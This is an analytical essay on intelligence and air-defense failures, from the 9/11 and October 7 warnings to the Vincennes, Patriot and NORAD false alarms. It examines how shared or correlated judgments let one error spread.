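After an intelligence failure, a government can make its agencies share what they know or have more of them reach their own judgments. The United States mostly chose sharing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because its agencies had failed to share information. Israel tried to have more agencies assess intelligence independently after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, because it had almost no competing analysis before the war.

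### A missed connection in June 2001

In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It knew he had a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, a cable in March reported that his companion Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it.

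On June 11, 2001, analysts from Washington met FBI agents in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls Jane, showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why anyone had followed the men in them and where the other photographs were. Jane knew Mihdhar's name and had found some intercept reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but she concluded that she could not give those to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission.

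A CIA analyst, whom the Commission calls Dave, was also there. He knew about the visa, Mihdhar's stated plan to visit New York and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He also knew that a source had placed Mihdhar with a man who had helped direct the Cole bombing. Nobody asked Dave what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he had answers.

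Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4. The FBI began looking for him only in late August, with a request marked "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. On September 11 he and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

A fused picture would probably have helped. Jane had not found the visa when she searched an intelligence database, because the CIA had never distributed its reports on tracking Mihdhar. But some CIA officers had this evidence and still missed what it meant. One of them, "John", reread the cables in May 2001 and decided that "something bad was definitely up". He was thinking about Malaysia, though, and did not check whether any of the men had entered the United States. He told the Commission that the CIA played "zone defense", watching a region, while the FBI played "man-to-man". The Commission thought the two approaches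 might have worked well together. The New York agents needed the CIA's files, and would have used them well because they worked differently from the CIA.

### The 2004 Act and Directive 203

In December 2004 Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*. Until then the head of the CIA had also led the other intelligence agencies. Congress gave that second job to a new Director of National Intelligence. It also gave a permanent basis in law to the National Counterterrorism Center, where staff from several agencies work from a common pool of reports, and told the agencies to share information more widely. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 108-359* (2004) describes the aim as turning a Cold War structure into an "integrated enterprise".

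Congress had also just learned how badly the agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons, so it wrote some protection for disagreement into the same law. The director must assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, often called red-teaming, where appropriate. Under the U.S. Code, reviewers also check whether finished reports separate the evidence from the analysts' assumptions and include alternative analyses "where appropriate". Each year they must survey intelligence staff about objectivity. In 2022, Congress added a requirement to train analysts in these standards, and it amended that requirement in December 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

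The director's office turned the duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. Analysts must consider plausible alternative hypotheses and are trained in techniques for doing so, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). For example, an analyst who thinks a covered truck carries a missile launcher has to say what else it might carry, and ideally what evidence would change her mind.

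Writing an alternative to her own conclusion takes an analyst little effort and probably catches some careless reasoning. But it doesn't replace a competing analysis, because she bases both versions on the same files, and if she wrongly trusts an informant, she is likely to trust him in both. She can also satisfy a reviewer with a weak alternative that nobody would choose. The extra hypothesis is a sign of care but not a second opinion, and the same is true when an AI system lists alternatives to its own answer.

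### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote several books on intelligence, thought Congress had misread the failure. In a 2004 essay, quoted in the blog post *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he called the story of the surprise "a product of hindsight". Someone who knows the outcome can easily pick one visa out of thousands of reports and blame how the agencies were organized. Bad luck or a skillful enemy might explain the failure just as well.

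Posner also argued that centralizing would slow reports on their way to the president, weaken competition among analysts and leave the president with fewer interpretations of ambiguous evidence. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his 2005 book, he accused the Commission and Congress of exaggerating the benefits of central control. The next year he told CIA lawyers that the changes "will amount to rather little" (Pincus, 2006, *Intelligence Redo Is Harshly Judged*). A reform can do harm and still achieve little, because a new layer of management can delay reports without making anyone share more.

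The hindsight argument is weak when applied to the meeting in New York. The agents there asked good questions at the time, without needing to foresee hijacked planes, and the man who could have answered them believed he was not allowed to. The argument is stronger against the idea that a director would have prevented the attacks, since the Commission itself says only that the CIA and FBI might have found Mihdhar.

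Posner's worry about lost competition applies less to the CIA, the DIA and INR, because Congress left their analysts in their own agencies, where they could still dissent from a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The risk is greater at the counterterrorism center, if other agencies come to rely on its reading of the shared reports. The columnist Jim Hoagland, in *Intelligence reform is falling short*, agreed with Posner that Congress had not fixed the problem, but thought Posner was sometimes wrong, particularly in underestimating the danger to civil liberties from a domestic intelligence agency.

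### Sharing breaks down again

The joint institutions depend on goodwill between agencies. Banco and Landay reported for Reuters in November 2026 that the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025. Joe Kent, then the center's head, had tried to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and FBI leaders told him the center was overstepping its authority. Congress had created the center largely to keep such disputes from harming counterterrorism.

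The same reporters say that work slowed at the National Intelligence Council, which had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia before the agency pulled back. Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. An official in the director's office disputed the overall account and said output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". Congress briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the director's office after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026.

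Former officials compared the disruption to the failures before September 11. They were warning of a risk, and the story does not link the disruption to any particular missed threat. Still, it shows that separate agencies do not automatically correct one another. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, said that officials were creating little lily pads, and that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". A disagreement can expose an error only if someone compares the two judgments, and making such comparisons is much of the council's job.

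### Israel after 1973

In 1973 Israel relied on one body, the military intelligence directorate Aman, to assess whether Egypt and Syria would attack. Aman believed that Egypt would not go to war without enough air power to win. Israelis still call this belief the *conceptzia*, or concept. Hanauer and Connell write that Israeli intelligence could not imagine Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, trying to force Israel to negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula by starting a war he did not expect to win. Ephraim Kam, who later headed analysis at Aman, said that his predecessors fitted every new development to the concept. The government did not heed a correct warning from the head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service.

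An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, concluded that Aman's dominance was a primary cause of the failure. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists the commission's four recommendations: the prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military, the foreign ministry should have a stronger research unit and take charge of political analysis, Mossad should have its own analysis unit, and Aman should keep to military questions. Another commission had proposed an adviser and a stronger foreign ministry unit in 1963, ten years before the war, but the government had largely ignored it.

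Mossad, the foreign ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, set up the new analysis units. The army also told its regional commands to write assessments that would compete with Aman's. Most of the other proposals lapsed. Kuperwasser (2007) writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the three intelligence services opposed an adviser, and that prime ministers did not want anyone between them and the services. Roll adds that Aman resisted losing its leading role. It kept the largest analysis staff, and the government still treated it as the main authority on most subjects. A small unit at the foreign ministry could disagree with Aman, but its position was much like INR's against the CIA.

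Aman also built dissent into its own organization. Kuperwasser, who ran its research division until 2006, describes a devil's advocate office of experienced officers who wrote papers arguing against the directorate's assessments and examined sudden changes for the worse that the defense establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went straight to the director and the main decision-makers, so a skeptical middle manager could not block them. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his or her own department.

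Analysts seldom wrote dissenting memos. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have included their opinions, and he says that senior officers did not criticize people who wrote such memos. He may be right, but he was a division head, and analysts who were afraid of him might not have told him. As with the absence of footnotes in American estimates, the scarcity of memos does not prove that analysts agreed.

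### October 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. By then Israel had several bodies that could assess Gaza, and Aman shared formal responsibility for it with Shin Bet. Roll writes that they all believed Hamas was extremely hostile but valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war. The politicians believed this too, and much of this view had started with them. The Jerusalem Post cites military intelligence sources who say that officers dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it until it fit.

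Israel was therefore getting fewer judgments than its organization chart implied. Hanauer and Connell found that Mossad and Shin Bet collected little of note about Hamas's plans and wrote little analysis of threats from Gaza. All the agencies also had little evidence, because leaders had moved collection toward Iran and Lebanon.

Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence found an early version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces over time, not an attack Hamas was about to launch. According to testimony to an inquiry led by the retired general Roni Numa, only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

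One of them, identified as "V", wrote to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". On the border, young women who watched the fence through cameras reported that men with maps were coming to study the ground and dig holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Lawfare adds that such observers had seen Hamas practice shelling tanks and try to knock out cameras. Superiors told the lookouts that the men with maps were farmers, and one commander threatened a lookout with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Hamas killed or captured many of the lookouts on October 7.

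The army had set up red teams that September to test the belief that Hamas was deterred, and at the end of the month they reported that they largely agreed with it. Unlike Team B, they do not seem to have been chosen to object, so their agreement could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* notes that the army had a devil's advocate unit but still concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning assumptions.

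Israel had both uniform thinking and poor information sharing, as officers shared the wrong conclusion much more widely than the evidence against it. Some senior officers who reviewed the 2022 plan did not know that intelligence had found the core of it four years earlier. Ynet's sources think that Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, first learned of the plan in late October 2023. Nobody had briefed the head of operations on it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

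A system that merged these records might have connected the two versions of the plan and set them beside the drills and the digging at the fence, which would have been a real gain. But analysts had for years described Hamas's exercises as being for show. If they had entered the drills under that label, or if a model had learned from their earlier labels, the fused picture would have shown the chief of staff a quiet border.

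The published investigations do not settle who was responsible. The head of Aman resigned in 2024. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer is considered to have firmly rejected the raid scenario, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. He has objected to the army's blaming him personally, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026). In a speech carried in Ynet's *October 7 was not an accident*, a former commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, called the failure "a disease that spread through the military" and said that nobody had investigated how it spread. On the third anniversary, Israelis were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, and critics feared that evidence would disappear in the meantime (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis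 ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

### One kind of failure for another

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because reforms that fix one fault tend to produce another. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and officials learn to ignore it. A single agreed estimate can hide a correct minority view. Several competing estimates preserve that view, but they also let a leader choose the one he already prefers, which is close to Muir's complaint about lily pads. A permanent devil's advocate objects so regularly that people stop listening. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) recounts that Posner came to a similar conclusion about the American reforms.

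Betts's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a final cure, but some tradeoffs are much better than others. If Dave had told the New York agents about the visa, the government would have gained a lead without losing a competing judgment. Sharing evidence makes experts' errors more alike and exposes secrets to more people, but it usually does less harm than sharing only a conclusion, because a person who has the evidence can still disagree.

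Adding more judges can also make each of them less careful. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, made this point in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards can share a common fault, each can assume that another is watching, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. If one reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, two equally careful and independent reviewers would catch 96 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, together they catch 75 percent, less than one careful reviewer working alone. Adding the second reviewer reduces the share of errors caught if both drop below about 55 percent.

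Nobody has measured whether this happened in Israel, but there are signs of it. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, recalls that on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, shortly before the Hamas attack, senior defense officials insisted that intelligence had changed its ways of thinking. He also quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who says that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. By that account, after fifty years of competing units and official skeptics, military intelligence had less internal dissent than it had in 1973. The reforms may not have caused this, since the political leadership's view of Hamas would have pushed any set of agencies toward the same conclusion.

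Some Israelis now want more central control. A former commander of Unit 8200 told Lappin, in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, that the lack of a central alert mechanism was a critical factor. JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight* points to the American director of national intelligence, the post whose creation Posner opposed. Aman is moving intelligence officers closer to the battlefield, according to *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026). In August, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) reported that soldiers, lookouts and security officials had told the October Council, which campaigns for a state inquiry, that personnel still fear raising warnings. If these accounts are right, personnel would not send a central alert desk many of the warnings it most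 needed.

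## Aircraft misidentified and shot down in networked air defense

Air defense crews must also decide how much to rely on other people's judgments, but they have only minutes. A ship that detects an aircraft can send the aircraft's position and identity to nearby ships and missile batteries within seconds. Crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, sometimes because this information never reached them and sometimes because they trusted it too much. Sharing more would help crews who lack information but could make overreliance worse.

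### How a track and its identity reach other crews

A ship's computer builds each track from radar measurements taken every few seconds. It then sends the track to other units over a tactical data link, a radio network that connects their computers. Each track has a number so that people on different ships can refer to the same object.

If six ships detected one airliner and all reported it, the link would carry six versions of the same track. NATO's links avoid this by making one unit responsible for reporting each track, normally the one with the best data. The other ships keep following the airliner on their own radars but don't transmit their versions unless their data become clearly better. This saves radio time and keeps the display readable, but a track on everyone's screen may come from a single radar.

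Before one ship can report for the rest, the computers have to decide that their tracks belong to the same object. Engineers call this track correlation, which is unrelated to the error correlation between judges. Suppose a cruiser and a frigate report positions that differ by 2 miles east to west and 1 mile north to south. A simple test compares this gap with the radars' usual errors:

D² = (Δx² + Δy²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

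Δx and Δy are the two differences in position, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the two radars in each direction. If these errors are 0.5 miles and 1 mile, D² is 5/1.25, or 4. When two radars with independent, unbiased errors follow the same aircraft, D² is below 6 about 95 percent of the time. A computer that uses 6 as its limit would therefore merge the two tracks.

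With that limit, it would also merge two aircraft that appeared less than about 2.7 miles apart. A stricter limit would keep them separate but would more often split one aircraft into two tracks. Real systems reduce both errors by also comparing altitude, speed and course. They still need careful alignment, because a radar that points one degree off puts an aircraft 60 miles away about a mile from its true position. The formula also assumes that the reports come from different radars. If one report is a copy of the other, merging them counts the same evidence twice. Some designs keep several possible matches open, but a display usually shows only one.

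An operator or a program labels each track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence may include an IFF reply, the aircraft's route, its radar emissions and the way it is flying. Other crews receive the label with the track, but not most of the reasons for it. A crew that receives "hostile" may not know whether another ship saw the aircraft fire a missile or an operator misread one signal. A crew that disagrees can send a conflicting label, but someone has to notice and settle the conflict. Mistakenly merging two tracks can also give a friendly aircraft an enemy's label.

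### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers and missiles. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had entered Iranian waters against standing orders.

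The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 9:47 a.m., 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters used the same airport. When an operator on the Vincennes checked the new contact's IFF signals, he picked up a civilian reply from the airliner and a military one, most likely from an F-14 fighter still on the ground. He matched the military reply to the aircraft that had just taken off.

In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggests how this happened. The operator had set the equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and that listening window did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried another aircraft's reply to the ship. The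 crew also had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using the military code the operator had detected.

The civilian reply did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both civilian and military replies. The officer coordinating air defense had a sailor look for the flight in a published schedule, but the sailor missed it. Cox blames the darkness in the combat information center (the room from which the crew fights the ship), the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late takeoff. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

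Then the crew lost track of the airliner's number.

| What happened | Track 4474 | Track 4131 |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides both track the airliner | The airliner, as tracked by Vincennes | The airliner, as tracked by Sides |
| The Aegis computer matches the two tracks | No longer the airliner's number | The airliner |
| The computer reuses the old number | A US Navy jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman | The airliner, climbing |
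| Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes asks about 4474 | "Descending, speed 450 knots" | Still climbing, at about 360 knots |

The computer had correctly matched the tracks, but Rogers was still using a number that now belonged to another aircraft. When he asked about that number, he got an accurate answer about the other aircraft, which made an airliner on a routine climb sound like a fighter diving to attack.

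In 1988, Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling of all and wrote that the investigation could not reconcile it with the recorded data. The crew's altitude reports to Rogers had been correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The sailor who kept the tactical picture then reported that it was descending, which the ship's own radar contradicted. Three other sailors on watch supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently. Cox's explanation accounts well for the report of a descent at 450 knots, but it doesn't explain why the reports went wrong only in the last 15 miles.

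Crowe thought the mistakes probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It was flying toward the ship at 5 to 6 miles a minute and had not answered the ship's radio warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide once he learned of the possible threat, and 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. The ship's crew had sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. But the airliner's pilot was talking to air traffic controllers for much of the flight, and the ship's crew sent no warnings on the controllers' frequencies.

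Crowe's argument assumes that Rogers could have learned nothing more in the time he had. But Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. Carlson had received the F-14 label, and his own radio warnings had also gone unanswered. He then had his crew point the ship's missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter with a radar warning receiver would probably have reacted, but this aircraft kept climbing steadily. It also gave off none of the radar signals expected from an F-14.

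He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than he had. He was right about the radar, which showed the airliner climbing, but wrong about what the crew had concluded from it. Crowe later noted that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft"; people still had to make that decision. The Sides was also under Rogers's tactical command, which may have made it harder to contradict him.

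Suppose Rogers thought there was an 80 percent chance that the contact was an F-14. If Carlson's observations were four times as likely with an airliner as with a fighter, they would have lowered that chance to 50 percent. By Crowe's reasoning, even a 50 percent chance might not have stopped Rogers from firing. But it could have led him to ask someone to check the altitude again, which they could have done with information available on his own ship.

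The data link had worked, giving the Sides both the track and the F-14 label. Sending more tracks would not have prevented the shootdown, because Rogers lacked Carlson's opinion, which Carlson kept to himself out of trust in the cruiser. The case therefore supports both explanations, though misplaced trust was the main fault. Two of Crowe's recommendations address the crew's part in the shootdown. He wanted engineers to consider showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior watchstander to confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain fires.

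### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the campaign in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) and considered the batteries' defense against missiles a success. The batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

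Friendly aircraft were far more common than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. If every sortie had passed every unit once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. Many aircraft never flew near most of the units, while others passed the same one repeatedly, but the Board also put the number of opportunities for a mistake in the millions. Over 2.5 million encounters, a system that wrongly fired in one in a million would attack two or three friendly aircraft.

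The Board found three shortfalls. The military's encrypted IFF system worked poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes also lacked good enough links and methods for exchanging and matching their tracks, though people tended to assume they did this routinely. As a result, a battery could be largely on its own. Finally, the Patriot's operating methods did not suit this war. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, so it ran mostly automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

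The poor links and identification friend or foe (IFF) suggest that crews had too little information, while the automatic operation suggests that they relied too heavily on the information they had. One of the two fatal shootdowns fits the first explanation better, and the other fits the second.

On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no direct data link to headquarters and relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and might have hesitated if they had seen a wider air picture with the Tornado in it. This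 shootdown supports the Board's complaint about isolated batteries better than the other one does, although the battery crew also accepted a computer's wrong classification.

On April 2, two Patriot batteries mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a missile, according to US Central Command's investigation. Patriot missiles then killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The batteries used the same type of radar and similar classification software, so something that misled one was likely to mislead the other. A commander could easily have found two matching reports more convincing than one despite this shared weakness.

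Suppose each of two batteries wrongly classifies one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile. Both will misclassify the same aircraft about once in a million if their errors are independent, but about 800 times in a million if their errors correlate at 0.8. A link between the batteries would mostly have helped them confirm each other's mistake. A link to a radar plane would have been more useful, because its crew used a different sensor and had other ways to recognize a friendly jet. The Board's case for more sharing is therefore strongest between different kinds of systems.

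### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew mistook a Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on the carrier after a mission. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed.

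The Navy released its investigation a year later. The cruiser's data link had been working poorly, its IFF equipment had faults, and watchstanders did not know enough about the situation to recognize the jets as their own. The investigators still concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. They also criticized a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

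A link that partly works can be more dangerous than one that fails completely. A crew that still sees some friendly aircraft on the screen may assume that any contact without a friendly label is an enemy, whereas a crew with a blank screen knows it is missing information.

IFF faults can mislead a crew in the same way. Suppose 95 percent of the contacts near a carrier are friendly, enemy weapons never send a friendly reply, and a working IFF system fails to get a reply from 1 percent of friendly aircraft. A contact that doesn't reply has a 16 percent chance of being friendly. If a fault causes the system to miss 40 percent of friendly replies, that chance rises to 88 percent. The screen would look the same in both cases, so a watchstander who didn't know about the fault would treat a friendly jet as a probable enemy.

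This case supports the Board more than the Vincennes case does. Others in the carrier group knew that the jets were returning, and the cruiser's crew could have learned this through a reliable link or a radio call. Misplaced trust may also have contributed, if watchstanders relied on displays without allowing for the faults. Better links would have helped with both problems only if they had also shown the crew which parts of the picture were missing.

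### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in a single incident. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had fired by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. As Jennings (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026*, neither government said which air defense unit was responsible.

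Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the incident later said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, rather than a ground battery, was probably responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a more specific account from The Wall Street Journal, in which one jet fired three missiles and brought down all three planes. TWZ could not confirm it, and CENTCOM declined to comment on the aircraft's suspected role. If the account is right, the three losses may reflect a single mistaken judgment rather than three separate failures of identification.

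Little more has become public since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still lists the three planes as friendly fire losses without naming a shooter or a cause. Of the four F-15Es it counts as lost in the war, Kuwait had destroyed three and Iran one.

A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that allied pilots are trained to send an IFF query to an unknown aircraft beyond visual range and, if no friendly reply comes back, to fly close enough to identify it by eye. He said that even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. A visual check gives the shooter evidence that does not depend on the network, so it can catch a wrong label as well as a missing one. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF on or what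 information the Kuwaitis had received about them. Until investigators establish this, the incident cannot be used as evidence for either explanation.

The US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later, CENTCOM gave its preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was continuing. The pilot was in good condition after a drone boat picked him up, according to Gordon (2026) in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*. Gordon's sources believe the other aircraft was also an F-16 and that both were defending ships.

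The day before CENTCOM's statement, Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had shot the plane down by mistake, though an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. As with Iraq's explanation of its aluminum tubes, the source had an obvious interest in the story, but at least the main part was true.

CENTCOM's wording does not reveal what went wrong. On the day CENTCOM issued its statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for any attack by friendly units on American or allied forces, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The new term would apply whether the pilot never received the other jet's position, received it with the wrong label, or identified the jet correctly but hit it while firing at a drone.

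## How one error spreads through a fused picture

The crews who shot down friendly and civilian aircraft often had no quick way to check the data behind a wrong label. Officers watching for Soviet nuclear missiles could compare the fused picture with data from some of the sensors that fed it. In 1979 and 1980, this helped them recognize that three mass attacks shown on their screens were false.

### False missile warnings at NORAD

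The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, ran the warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined satellite and radar reports and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and the backup center all showed the attack. All three repeated the output of one computer system, so an officer who took the matching screens for three confirmations would have been wrong. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the test software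 had moved into the live display in a way NORAD could not reproduce.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The satellites showed no launches either. Brown wrote that officers had judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while a short history titled *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not on board.

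The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3 and many more 18 seconds later. Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, records that the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first reading, and that the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles six minutes after that. On June 6, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false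 counts came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

According to the former defense secretary Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but PBS says the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m. The June 3 alarm came at about the hour Gates describes and produced similar numbers, so the calls may have been made then.

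### Why the sensor checks worked

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers disbelieved the June displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons depended on the chip failing at random, so they would have helped less against the 1979 test scenario, which NORAD's staff could not immediately recognize as false from the display.

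The sensor check did not depend on how realistic the false attack looked. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself, so a heat source that causes a false alarm on a satellite will not normally cause one on a radar. The satellites and the newest radars for spotting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts. The 1979 scenario entered through NORAD's computers, and the chip that failed in 1980 was in a device that prepared NORAD's results for transmission. The direct lines bypassed both, so neither fault could alter their data.

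NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear throughout the June alarms. Its officers could therefore tell the other posts that there was no attack, but they could not see the false numbers their equipment was sending. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages. It also built a separate test center for $16 million and stopped sending missile counts in its line checks, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, he would usually compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

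Warning people about a test can also help them catch errors. In March 1980, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the second day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The other participants recognized the mistake immediately because the organizers had told them about the test 72 hours in advance.

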